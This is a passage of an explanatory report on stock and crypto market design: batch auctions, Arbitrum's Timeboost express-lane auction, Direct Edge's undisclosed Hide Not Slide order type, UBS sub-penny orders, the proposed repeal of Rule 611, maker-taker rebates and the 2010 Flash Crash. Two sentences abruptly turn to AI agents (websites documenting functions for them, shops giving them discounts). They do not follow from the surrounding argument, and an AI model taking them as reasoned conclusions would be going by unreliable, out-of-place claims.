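Batches also reduce the load on the exchange's computers. A continuous market processes messages about each share one at a time, so a sudden flood of them creates a queue. Aquilina and colleagues note that investigators suspect such a backlog contributed to the violent swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batches would attract more shares to the best prices and so make small crashes less likely.

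The auctions delay each order by half the interval between them on average, or 50 milliseconds if the exchange holds ten a second, which no human trader would notice. Aldridge raises a more serious objection, that no trade can reveal new information between auctions. She cites a review of European periodic auctions by the EU's markets regulator, which found that traders had tied 99.9% of the orders to prices set on the continuous markets that the auctions might have been expected to replace.

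Taiwan offers the best test on a large market, although its stock exchange gave up frequent auctions rather than adopting them. The exchange matched orders in auctions throughout the day, and between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for the open and close.

Researchers disagree about whether investors gained. A March 2021 draft of *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) reported that adverse selection rose, as the theory of sniping predicts, and made trading more expensive. The November draft still reported a substantial rise in adverse selection, but found that other components of trading costs fell and partly offset it. Trading volume also grew, but Indriawan and colleagues think sniping was the likely reason, so higher volume is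 weak evidence that the change helped investors.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) takes the opposite view, crediting continuous trading with narrower spreads, more volume and more stable prices. The firm makes its money in continuous markets. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Aldridge, has no such interest behind it and also finds better liquidity and more accurate prices for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in price accuracy for large ones. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more than before.

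The timing of the switch makes all these results harder to trust. It came in the middle of the pandemic crash, after two weeks in which falling prices had wiped out $340 billion of market value, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Traders also gained several new types of order on the same day, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). Any comparison with the weeks before has to separate the effect of ending the auctions from the effects of the crash and the new order types.

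Taiwan's interval was also fifty times as long as the one Budish and his co-authors suggest. Investors there waited 2.5 seconds on average, long enough for prices elsewhere to move a good deal. The evidence shows that five-second auctions can be too slow for smaller companies, and it supports the claim that continuous trading exposes market makers to more sniping. But it is weak evidence about auctions held ten times a second, which no large stock market has adopted for its main trading.

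Exchanges may be reluctant to end the speed race because they earn money from it. Budish, Lee and Shim (2020), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, model the US market and conclude that competition keeps trading fees low, while exchanges make their real profits from selling speed. An exchange that ended the race would make its own fast connections worth much less.

### Auctioning the fast lane

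Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, went further than selling equipment and began to sell priority. A single computer, the sequencer, orders the network's transactions by arrival, and for years traders competed to reach it first. Since 17 April 2025, a system called Timeboost has auctioned access to an express lane, one minute at a time.

Bidders have 45 seconds to submit secret bids, and the auction closes about 15 seconds before the minute being sold begins. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $30 and $20, the winner gets the lane for $20. Because a bidder's own bid does not set the price it pays, it has no reason to offer less than it thinks the lane is worth. During its minute, the winner's transactions go straight to the sequencer, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. The winner can also resell its access.

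The designers hoped that firms would spend money on bids instead of faster equipment, and that the proceeds would go to the Arbitrum DAO, through which holders of the network's token govern it. In the example of the ten firms, the $90 would go to whoever had bought the lane, and the auction would recover part of it. Unless the market maker had bought the lane itself, its cancellation would wait 200 milliseconds while the sniper's order went through, so it would lose the $90 every time and charge its customers to cover the loss. An auction can stop firms from wasting money on speed, but ordinary investors benefit only if the proceeds are returned to them.

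Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express transactions, with data that now run to 13 April 2026. Anyone could bid, but only 32 bidders won, and three of them took 99.74% of the rounds. Two of the three, Selini Capital and Wintermute, are trading firms that together won 77% of the rounds. The third, Kairos, is a reseller. A typical round drew two bids. Winners bid on average 2.46 times what they paid, so weak competition often let them get the lane for much less than they were willing to pay.

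The buyers used the lane mainly for a kind of sniping. On many of Arbitrum's exchanges, a program sets the price of a currency from the contents of a shared pool of money, and the price changes only when someone trades. When the currency rises on a conventional exchange such as Binance, the pool keeps selling at the old price until a trader buys enough to correct it. That trader profits at the expense of the people who funded the pool. These trades earned $2.54 on average when they went through the express lane and $1.11 when they didn't.

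The auction returned some of this money. By April 2026 the DAO had collected 2,443 ether, worth about $7.1 million. Messias and Torres count about 5,580 ether of arbitrage profit in the express lane, so buyers paid roughly 43% of that profit in fees. The true share is probably lower, because their count leaves out some exchanges and currencies.

Timeboost did less to cut waste. About 30% of express transactions failed, and most of the failures look like unsuccessful arbitrage attempts. The network-wide failure rate fell only slightly, from 13.8% before launch to 12.6% after. Messias and Torres conclude that the system moved the spam into the express lane instead of getting rid of it.

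The DAO's income then began to shrink. A firm that buys a minute is betting that a price will jump during it, and on average winners used the lane in only 11% of the minute's blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions. Paying for a single transaction once the price has moved is cheaper, and Kairos made this possible by buying whole minutes and selling access one transaction at a time. In February 2026 it opened dedicated lanes for trading against conventional exchanges, and Selini and Wintermute, the auction's two strongest bidders, moved much of their business there. Kairos won 91% of the rounds from 13 February onwards, and the average price of a minute, which had usually been between $10 and $30, fell to $5.65.

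Two other studies that Messias and Torres cite reach similar conclusions. Mamageishvili and colleagues (2025) found that bidders struggle to predict what a minute will be worth. Öz and colleagues (2026) found that last-moment resale weakens competition in the original auction and cuts the network's income.

Kairos also made the lane less reliable. Nearly half of the transactions it forwarded failed, and senders paid Kairos nothing for those. Messias and Torres traced a group of six transactions aimed at the same opportunity. The first two succeeded and the other four failed. All six worked when run separately, which suggests that Kairos had not checked whether they would interfere with each other. An attacker could exploit the same flaw to fill the network's blocks with transactions that are meant to fail.

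Messias and Torres would shorten the rounds so that bidders pay for less unneeded time and smaller firms can afford to take part. They also consider limiting how often one bidder can win, but a firm could evade the limit by bidding under several names unless the network verified bidders' identities.

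## Special order types: functions only some traders knew about

A trader without a faster connection or a winning bid can still get ahead of others by using a different order type, which is a named set of instructions telling the exchange how to handle an order. A plain limit order sets a price and waits in the book. Other types stay hidden from the public, follow the best price elsewhere, as IEX's pegged orders do, or expire if they cannot trade immediately.

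US exchanges created many more special order types after 2005, when the SEC adopted a set of trading rules called Regulation NMS. Rule 611, the order protection rule, generally forbids a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. If one exchange offers a share at $10.00, another may not sell it at $10.01 while that offer stands. A companion rule stops traders from "locking" the market, which means displaying a bid equal to another exchange's offer price. The law firm Katten explains that the SEC wanted people to post good prices publicly and thought they would if nobody could ignore their quotes.

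These rules made some ordinary trades awkward. Suppose 100 shares are for sale at $10.01 on one exchange and 5,000 at $10.02 on another. An investor who wants all 5,100 cannot just buy from the second exchange, because the first has a better price. Exchanges therefore accept intermarket sweep orders. The investor uses one to inform the second exchange that they have also sent an order for the 100 cheaper shares, so the second exchange can fill its order immediately.

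Many order types began as responses to Regulation NMS, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Traders can combine them and add further settings. The brokerage Robinhood told the SEC that exchanges offer an estimated 2,000 variations.

### How an order loses its place

The ban on locked markets led to the order type that caused the most trouble. The prices in this example come from *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc.* (2015), the SEC order that settled its case against two exchanges run by Direct Edge.

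The best bid anywhere is $7.99, and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. A broker sends Direct Edge an order to buy 200 shares at $8.00 and instructs it to hold the order there rather than route it to the other exchange. Traders often prefer to wait because many exchanges pay whoever posts a quote and charge whoever trades against it. Displaying the bid at $8.00 would lock the market, so Direct Edge lowers it to $7.99, a procedure called price sliding.

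A moment later a trading firm sends an identical order marked "Hide Not Slide". The exchange displays this one at $7.99 too, but keeps it hidden in the book at $8.00. Then someone buys the last shares offered elsewhere at $8.00, and the best offer rises to $8.01. Direct Edge can now display both bids at $8.00. It gives the broker's order a new time stamp, but the firm's order keeps its original one.

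| | Broker's ordinary order | Firm's Hide Not Slide order |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | First | Second |
| Displayed price before the change | $7.99 | $7.99 |
| Highest price it could pay before the change | $7.99 | $8.00 |
| Time stamp after the change | New | Original |
| Place in the queue at $8.00 | Second | First |

If someone now offers to sell 200 shares at $8.00, the firm buys them all and the broker buys none. If the price then rises to $8.05, the firm has gained $10 and the broker's customer has missed the rise. The customer buys only if more sellers arrive, which is more likely when the price is about to fall. The firm could get ahead without a faster connection because it knew that the exchange's message format included a setting, the letter "h", that would keep its place.

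### What Direct Edge told its members

Direct Edge's exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, together handled 10–12% of US share trading. Hide Not Slide began as a request from a customer, a high-frequency firm that the SEC calls Trading Firm A. In late 2008 the firm complained that price sliding made it lose its place in the queue. It said an alternative would probably raise its orders from 4–5 million a day to 12–15 million.

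When Direct Edge introduced the new type in May 2009, it emailed its subscribers and posted a notice on its website explaining that orders without the setting would lose priority. But over the following year, while it was applying to register EDGA and EDGX as exchanges, it changed how the order type worked on EDGX. A Hide Not Slide order like the one in the example would now wait at the midpoint, $7.995, and could pay up to $8.00. Direct Edge had planned to rank another kind of hidden midpoint order ahead of it, but reversed that ranking after Firm A and another high-frequency firm, Trading Firm B, objected. It did not put these changes in the rules it filed with the SEC.

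From July 2010 until late 2014, those rules described a single price-sliding process, under which a repriced order received a new time stamp. The exchanges actually ran three processes, and the rules never mentioned Hide Not Slide. The technical specifications, which programmers use to connect to an exchange, mentioned it but stated the wrong hidden price for EDGX and did not explain when an order on EDGA would keep its time stamp. Direct Edge gave a complete account to Firms A and B and to some other members, including some who had asked.

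Members who did not understand the differences could lose out even if they kept sending the same orders. EDGX had opened with Hide Not Slide as the default, but in October 2010 Direct Edge switched the default to ordinary price sliding and updated the specifications. It noted internally that it could lose substantial revenue if important high-frequency firms failed to react, so it reminded them to mark their orders.

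For a short time the function even let later sellers trade before earlier ones. Suppose a seller was offering shares at $8.00 on EDGX when a Hide Not Slide order to buy at $8.00 arrived, marked "post only" so that its owner would be paid for posting. The two orders did not trade, and the next seller to arrive at $8.00 traded with the hidden buyer while the first was still waiting. Some members complained that others were jumping the queue, and EDGX changed its system in September 2010, again without filing a new rule.

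In January 2015 the two exchanges agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In *SEC Charges UBS Subsidiary With Disclosure Violations* (2015), Shayne Stevenson, a lawyer for the whistleblower Haim Bodek, called it the largest penalty ever against a financial exchange. The exchanges also had to record who had asked for each new order type and why, and to give all members and the public the same information. For three years their chief executives had to certify that the rules described every order type.

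The SEC did not object to Hide Not Slide itself. In late 2014, about two months before the penalty, it had approved rules that described the function properly. The settlement contains no estimate of what uninformed members lost, so it is much better evidence that Direct Edge treated members unequally than of how much the unequal treatment cost them.

### UBS and flash orders

Three days after the Direct Edge settlement, the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay more than $14.4 million over its dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders. The pool was large, trading nearly 10.7 billion shares in a single quarter, according to a case summary at NYU Law. The SEC (2015) found that UBS had not told all its subscribers about an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which it pitched almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency firms.

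UBS's PrimaryPegPlus order type let traders set prices in fractions of a cent, which Regulation NMS prohibits for most shares. If an investor bid $10.00, someone using PrimaryPegPlus might bid $10.001 and go to the front for an extra 10 cents per 100 shares. UBS accepted hundreds of millions of sub-penny orders between May 2008 and March 2011, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UBS's Dark Pool Was Shady* (2015). Ordinary subscribers who bid in whole cents lost their place in line to these orders.

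Publishing the details would therefore have solved much of the problem at Direct Edge but not at UBS, where the function was itself illegal. UBS also thought some fast traders' orders endangered its own customers. The brokerage Themis Trading, a critic of high-frequency trading, quotes an internal email from January 2010 in which an employee proposed keeping such traders away from the orders of UBS's own trading programs. Themis points out that not all other users of the pool got that protection.

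Flash orders gave some traders an advantage that anyone could know about. Suppose a buyer sent an exchange an order for 100 shares at $10.01 when the only offer at that price was on another exchange. The first exchange would normally have had to pass the order on or cancel it. With a flash order, it first showed the order to its own members for a fraction of a second, and any of them could sell at $10.01.

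The buyer might gain, since a trade at the first exchange could be cheaper than paying the other exchange's fee. The seller whose public $10.01 offer had set the price got no trade. The buyer also risked paying more, because a fast member who saw the order but did not fill it could buy the 100 shares on the other exchange first and offer them back at $10.02. Only firms with computers could react to an order shown so briefly.

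Flash orders relied on an exception in the SEC's quoting rules that dated from the days of trading floors, when a broker's spoken quote might last only a moment. The SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* (2009) proposed ending it because it might no longer be necessary or appropriate in automated markets.

### Is complexity a fair defence?

Defenders of complex order types say the orders meet real needs and that exchanges file them with the regulator. The first claim is largely true. Direct Edge and its competitors developed price sliding to obey the ban on locked markets. A market maker that is sure of its place in the queue can also quote better prices. Even Hide Not Slide helped some other traders. While the $8.00 offer stood elsewhere, anyone who sent Direct Edge an order to sell 200 shares at $7.99 would have received $8.00 a share from the hidden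 bid, $2 more in total than from the ordinary one.

Rosenblatt Securities, a brokerage that studied order types in 2013, found no conspiracy behind them. According to a Traders Magazine report that the SEC cites, it also concluded that their growth "undoubtedly creates opportunities for the savviest market participants".

The claim about filing fails in Direct Edge's case because the function it filed was not the one it ran. It began sending draft corrections to the SEC's staff in July 2011 but did not formally file them until three years later. The public specifications are a better defence, since members could learn from them that Hide Not Slide existed and that it hid an order at a better price. But members could not learn exactly where the order would rank on EDGX, or that it would usually keep its time stamp on EDGA, which are the details that matter most to a trader whose profit depends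 on being first in the queue.

Unequal knowledge of the rules is a different wrong from unequal speed. Traders who know they are slow can choose a pegged order, quote more cautiously or hire a faster broker, but those who misunderstand how the exchange ranks orders cannot protect themselves in these ways and may blame their losses on bad luck. Unequal knowledge is also much cheaper to correct. If the broker in the example had known to add an "h", its order would have stayed ahead of the trading firm's without any new equipment.

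Secret functions fail even the standard of equal rules, because the published rules don't fully determine who trades. Secrecy also undermines the argument that slower investors might accept a worse place in the queue in return for narrower spreads, since they can't agree to terms they don't know about. Disclosure is therefore a minimum condition for any such privilege, so a website should also document any functions it provides for AI agents.

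Flash orders showed that disclosure alone does not make a privilege fair. Disclosure also helps little when there is too much to read. Even if an exchange accurately published thousands of order-type combinations, firms with specialist staff would still make better use of them than a small broker.

### The proposal to repeal Rule 611

On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed a more drastic remedy, the repeal of both Rule 611 and the ban on locked markets. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005. In the example, repealing the ban would let Direct Edge display the broker's bid at $8.00 as soon as it arrived, so the bid would not lose its place. But exchanges could still adopt their own bans.

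The SEC argues that the rules have made trading so complex that firms with advanced programs and plenty of data may have an advantage. Because nobody may ignore an exchange's best quote, brokers in practice have to reach every exchange, directly or through another firm, and pay for its data. That guarantees income to new exchanges and, in the SEC's view, has helped raise the number of US stock exchanges to 17. The SEC also thinks spreading trading over so many order books has encouraged the race for speed. It believes Rule 611 is unnecessary given modern technology and brokers' duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the best terms reasonably available for a customer.

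The complexity argument for repealing Rule 611 is stronger than the speed argument. Britain has no equivalent rule, yet Aquilina and colleagues found frequent races there, so races would probably continue in America after repeal. The savings may also be modest. The SEC expects only about four small or mid-sized brokers to disconnect from each of five small exchanges, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). It estimates the total benefit at $54.2 million to $77.0 million a year. A price one cent worse on 5.4 billion shares would cost investors about the lower of those amounts.

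Most objections concern that possibility. The SEC's economists studied quotes for small numbers of shares that Rule 611 does not protect. They found that wholesalers, the firms that fill most small investors' orders, traded at worse prices than those quotes 15–18% of the time, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*. The SEC does not expect the average price for small investors to change much. But *Letter Type B*, a form letter from individual investors, quotes the SEC's admission that worse prices "would transfer value from the retail investors to the wholesalers".

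Citadel Securities, a large wholesaler, wants to keep the rule. It told the SEC that repeal could move small investors' orders away from exchanges and so weaken the public quotes (Chmiel, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*). The brokers' trade association SIFMA supports simpler rules but warned that its members might keep paying for every exchange's data while losing the price protection. Five senators and the campaign group Better Markets also opposed the plan, though the SEC had cited an earlier Better Markets letter about fragmented trading and high-frequency traders to support its case.

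In *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), the law firm Sidley questions the claim that today's connections make the rule unnecessary, because the rules themselves encouraged firms to build those connections. Sidley also expects that brokers who pass over a better price will need to document their reasons carefully. Customers would find those reasons harder to check than compliance with a fixed rule, and the European records that Sagade and colleagues studied suggest that a broad duty of best execution does not guarantee that customers will benefit from their broker's advantages.

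The comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the SEC received about 1,200 comments. Gayed reports that in October Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, called the end of Rule 611 "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Selway said staff would make recommendations on exchange fees and minimum price steps at the same time. Until the SEC adopts a final rule, exchanges and brokers must still comply with Rule 611.

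## Maker-taker rebates: paying some traders and charging others

Traders competed for places in Direct Edge's queue partly to earn rebates. The exchange charges the trader who accepts a quote, called the taker, and pays part of that fee to the trader who posted it, called the maker. According to Guedj and Zhang, the trading network Island introduced this scheme in 1997 to compete with Nasdaq. Good quotes attract takers, and Rule 611 made such quotes more valuable by steering orders to the exchange with the best displayed price.

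Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.01. The exchange charges takers $0.003 a share, pays makers $0.002 and keeps $0.001. A taker who buys a share pays $10.013 in all, and a taker who sells one receives $9.997. Buying and then selling therefore costs 1.6 cents, although the displayed spread is one cent. The table shows where the money goes, and what would change if the taker fee were $0.001 and the exchange kept all of it, with no rebate for makers.

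| Cents per share, for a purchase followed by a sale | Taker fee of $0.003 | Taker fee of $0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed spread | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fees | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Taker's total cost** | **1.6** | **1.2** |
| Makers' income (spread plus rebates) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Exchange's income | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In practice, exchanges pass on more of the fee. Joseph Saluzzi of Themis Trading told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that exchanges keep only about $0.0002 a share, as Schmerken (2026) reports in *SEC's Broader Reg NMS Overhaul Could Delay Access Fee, Tick Sizes*. At that margin, an exchange that charged $0.001 a share could still pay makers about $0.0008.

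### Why fast firms are best placed to collect

Any member of the exchange may earn the rebate, so the scheme meets the standard of equal rules. But an order earns the rebate only if it trades, which depends on its place in the queue. US exchanges generally quote shares in whole cents, so nobody can bid between $10.00 and $10.01, and the earliest orders at $10.00 trade first.

Suppose buyers have posted orders for 5,000 shares at $10.00. On a calm day, sellers fill the first 1,000 shares in the queue and the quotes do not change. The buyer of those shares gains half a cent a share against the mid price of $10.005, or 0.7 cents a share ($7 in total) with the rebate. On a bad day, sellers fill the whole queue and the quotes fall to $9.99 and $10.00. Everyone in the queue loses half a cent a share against the new mid price, or 0.3 cents after the rebate.

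An order at the front of the queue can trade whether the price then holds or moves against it, while an order at the back usually trades only when the price is moving against it. A fast firm is more likely to reach the front when a new price level opens. If it is stuck at the back, it can cancel when it sees the orders ahead of it disappearing. A slower trader who posts the same order is entitled to the same rebate but collects it mostly on trades that lose money.

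In its 2010 concept release, the SEC asked whether rebates were "unfair to long-term investors" because they would go mainly to high-frequency firms. The example shows why those firms are likely to receive most of the rebates, but not what share they receive.

### When the broker chooses the exchange

The broker's choice of exchange can also leave a customer's order with a poor chance of trading. Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and is willing to wait. The best bid on a second exchange is also $10.00, but that exchange charges takers only $0.001 a share and pays no rebate. Sellers receive $9.999 a share there and $9.997 on the first exchange, so they go to the second exchange first.

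Buy orders on the expensive exchange trade mainly after those on the cheaper one have run out, which tends to happen when many people are selling and the price is about to fall. If the price rises to $10.05 instead, a customer whose order is still waiting misses a $5 gain. The broker earns 20 cents if the order trades on the expensive exchange and nothing if it trades on the cheaper one.

*Can Brokers Have It All?* (Battalio, Corwin and Jennings, 2016) found evidence of this conflict. Some retail brokers seemed to send orders wherever the payments were largest. They sold their customers' market orders, which trade immediately, and sent limit orders to venues with large rebates. In both a private set of limit orders and a broad sample of trades from US market data, limit orders did worse on several measures where fees and rebates were higher.

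This is a correlation between venues, so it may reflect differences between traders who choose high-rebate exchanges and those who do not. The explanation matters less for customers whose brokers choose the exchange, because their orders do worse on high-rebate exchanges whatever the reason.

Some exchanges do the reverse, charging makers and paying takers. Markets Media's *Quantifying the Cost of Maker-Taker Markets* explains that takers prefer to go to these exchanges first, so makers there in effect pay for a better place in line. It adds that studies of execution prices miss part of the economics because the rebate goes to the broker, not the investor.

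As with co-location, the customer benefits from the rebate only if the broker passes it on, for example through lower commissions. In the example, that would give the customer 20 cents an order, which would make up for missed gains of $5 only if the choice of exchange caused them on fewer than about one order in 25.

### What happened in Toronto

In theory, a rebate might change nothing. A market maker willing to sell a share for $10.01 without a rebate does equally well selling it for $10.008 with a rebate of 0.2 cents. Competition would push the price down to $10.008, and the taker would pay 0.2 cents more in fees, for the same total of $10.01. Angel, Harris and Spatt made this argument in 2011. Colliard and Foucault then proved a version of it, showing that in a market without frictions, only the amount the exchange keeps affects trading.

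*Subsidizing Liquidity* (Malinova and Park, 2015) tests this using a fee change on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Until October 2005, takers paid 0.02% of the value of a trade, and makers neither paid nor received anything. On 1 October the exchange switched companies also listed on the American exchanges Nasdaq or AMEX to the maker-taker scheme. Takers in those shares then paid 0.4 Canadian cents a share, and makers received 0.275 cents. Other companies stayed on the old scheme, with a slightly lower fee.

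Malinova and Park paired each of 65 companies in the new scheme with a similar one in the old, and compared each pair over the two months before and after the switch. Because the fee changed from a percentage to a fixed amount per share, the exchange kept more on cheap shares and less on expensive ones. For 22 companies with share prices between about $4 and $12, the amount it kept hardly changed on average, so any effect on those shares came from charging one side and paying the other.

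A draft of *Subsidizing Liquidity* reports that the effective spread for the 22 companies fell by 11 basis points compared with their pairs. With the taker fee included, it fell by 1.5 basis points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Takers got better prices and paid for them through the fee, as the theory predicts.

The theory did not predict that makers would also gain. Their revenue, including the rebate, rose by 9 basis points because they lost less to better-informed traders. Malinova and Park think this happened because of how small investors pay for trades. Retail brokers generally charged them a flat commission, such as $9.99 a trade, so small investors saw the narrower displayed spread but not the higher fee. They responded by posting fewer orders and accepting other people's quotes more often. Small investors tend to be less well informed than other takers, so makers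 became less likely to trade against someone who knew more than they did.

The exchange's data did not label small investors, so the economists classed as retail 337 of 2,833 trading accounts that often traded fewer than 100 shares and rarely sold short. They detected no change in these traders' costs, even if brokers passed on every fee. If brokers left their commissions unchanged, they bore the higher fees themselves. This is evidence against the complaint, then common in the Canadian press, that small investors were paying for the rebates. But the study covers only two months of the new scheme, and high-frequency trading in Toronto had barely begun at the time.

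The 22 companies' wider spreads, which averaged 3.45 cents before the change, also left more room for prices to adjust. A US share that already trades with a one-cent spread has no such room, because no market maker may quote $10.008. Makers who want the rebate can only join the queue at $10.01, so the taker's fee lengthens the queue instead of improving the price. Foucault, Kadan and Kandel reach a related theoretical conclusion, that a fixed minimum price step stops quotes from cancelling out the rebate.

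Evidence from the United States is less favourable to rebates than evidence from Toronto. Cardella, Hao and Kalcheva studied US fee changes between 2008 and 2010 and found that the split between fee and rebate did not affect quoted spreads. Malinova and Park object that those changes usually also altered the amount the exchange kept.

In February 2015 Nasdaq ran a cleaner test on 14 stocks. It cut the taker fee from 30 cents per 100 shares to 5 and the rebate from about 29 cents to 4, so its income per trade stayed the same. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*, high rebates had attracted both useful market makers and sophisticated traders trying to profit from the fee structure.

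### The case for paying makers

Exchanges defend rebates as payment for a service that benefits people who do not pay for it. A public quote shows everyone what a share is worth, and wholesalers use it as a benchmark when they fill small investors' orders away from the exchanges. Makers risk losing money to snipers, and traders can avoid that risk by waiting for others to post, so too few might post without payment.

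Cboe (2026) asked the SEC in August to remove its limits on taker fees so that exchanges could reward displayed quotes. Kevin Kennedy, a Nasdaq executive, also wants the limits removed so that Nasdaq can use rebates to compete. Anthony Melillo of the trading-software firm FlexTrade warns that lower fees combined with smaller price steps would cut market makers' profits. They might then show fewer shares or move their orders to venues that hide them, Schmerken reports.

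The Toronto results partly support this defence. Displayed spreads narrowed, and the amount on offer at the best prices rose. Traders who deal off the exchange at prices tied to its quotes get the narrower spread without paying the taker fee. Takers on the exchange got no better price overall, because the fee cost them as much as the better quotes saved.

The defence of rebates is therefore strongest for shares with wide spreads, where a rebate can encourage traders to quote a better price, and weakest for heavily traded shares with a one-cent spread, where many traders are already willing to post quotes. A rebate set at the same rate for all shares pays makers in both cases.

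### The cap, the court cases and the delays

US regulators capped the taker fee at $0.003 a share in 2005. Rule 611 can force a broker to trade on whichever exchange has the best quote, so without a cap that exchange could charge the broker almost anything. The cap also indirectly limits rebates, because exchanges fund them from the fee.

The SEC later tried to measure the effects of rebates directly. In 2018 it adopted a pilot that would have cut the cap to $0.001 for one group of shares and banned rebates for another, leaving the rest for comparison, partly to reduce brokers' conflicts of interest in choosing where to send orders. Several exchanges sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court struck the pilot down before it began, ruling that the SEC lacked the authority to run it. The pilot would have covered American shares with one-cent spreads, which the Toronto study could not.

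In September 2024 the SEC cut the cap to $0.001 for almost all shares without waiting for an experiment. At the same time it reduced the minimum price step to half a cent for shares whose quoted spread averages 1.5 cents or less, according to *Road to Implementation* (2025), a post by the exchange MEMX.

The SEC changed the fee and the step together because a fee that is too high compared with the step "can create pricing distortions", as quoted in SIFMA's *Request for Immediate Extension of Tick Size and Access Fee Compliance Dates*. If the spread in the example fell to half a cent and the fee stayed at $0.003, buying and then selling would cost 1.1 cents, more than half of it in fees. With a fee of $0.001, the total would be 0.7 cents.

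The 2024 rules also require exchanges to set fees and rebates that traders can work out when they trade. Exchanges often base their rates on how much a firm trades over a month, so a broker may not know the true cost of an order until the month ends. FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Regulation NMS Compliance Deadlines* gives February 2026 as the deadline for this requirement.

The lower cap has not yet taken effect. Cboe and others challenged it in court, and the SEC suspended it until the court ruled. The court rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the SEC then gave the industry until November 2026 to comply. In February 2026 the exchange MEMX asked for more time on shares that would keep the one-cent step and for a cap of $0.0015 on shares moving to half a cent.

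On 11 June 2026, the day it proposed repealing Rule 611, the SEC postponed both the cap and the smaller step to the first business day of November 2027. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) cites the number of other systems changes firms had to make that year. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange, Cboe and SIFMA had favoured a delay. Matt Billings of Robinhood had asked for one so that firms would not have to rewrite their systems twice, once for the new fees and again if Rule 611 changed.

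Themis Trading and Better Markets opposed further delay. Better Markets (2026) argued that the SEC had already weighed the competing interests before cutting the cap and should not undo the cut through exemptions. The order keeps the lower cap in the rules, but Atkins (2026), in *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, told staff to review by the end of the year whether the caps and price steps should change. Gayed reports that the staff's recommendations will accompany any change to Rule 611. Unless the SEC changes the rules first, exchanges may charge up to $0.003 until the lower cap takes effect in November 2027.

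Robert Battalio, one of the three economists who studied brokers' routing, proposes instead to require quotes to include the fee and then abolish the cap. In the example, a trader would see a bid of $9.997 and an offer of $10.013. An exchange that raised its fee to pay makers more would therefore make its prices look worse, unless the larger payments attracted quotes good enough to offset the higher fee.

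A cap limits the fees takers pay, but the displayed price still leaves out the subsidy. Any payment to one class of participant has to come from another, and those who pay cannot judge whether the subsidy is worthwhile if they see only prices before fees. A shop could do the same by listing one price for everyone, giving AI agents a discount, and recovering the money through a service charge at the checkout that people use.

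## The 2010 Flash Crash: privileged traders without duties

A rebate pays a trader for posting a quote but does not oblige the trader to post another when prices are falling. By 2010 fast firms supplied many of the quotes in American markets, and many of those firms could stop at any time. On the afternoon of 6 May, a large number of them stopped. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. The fall briefly cut the value of American shares by $1 trillion, according to The Trade, a trade magazine.

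That September, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash. MarketWatch published an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010, revised 2014), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed confidential records that identify the account behind every trade in the futures market. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

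### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The fall began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager who fears a fall can sell E-minis and keep the shares, since a gain on the futures will offset a loss on the shares. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the joint report, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that waiting buy orders for the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

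At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken the company more than five hours.

Fast traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce it. In the same four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total, and the price fell by 3%. Heavy trading made the fund company's program sell faster. If 50,000 contracts had traded in one minute, it would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, it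 would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all trading, yet their combined holding rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

At that moment a safeguard in the exchange's computer stopped trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its 2:32 level. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold about half of its contracts while the price was recovering.

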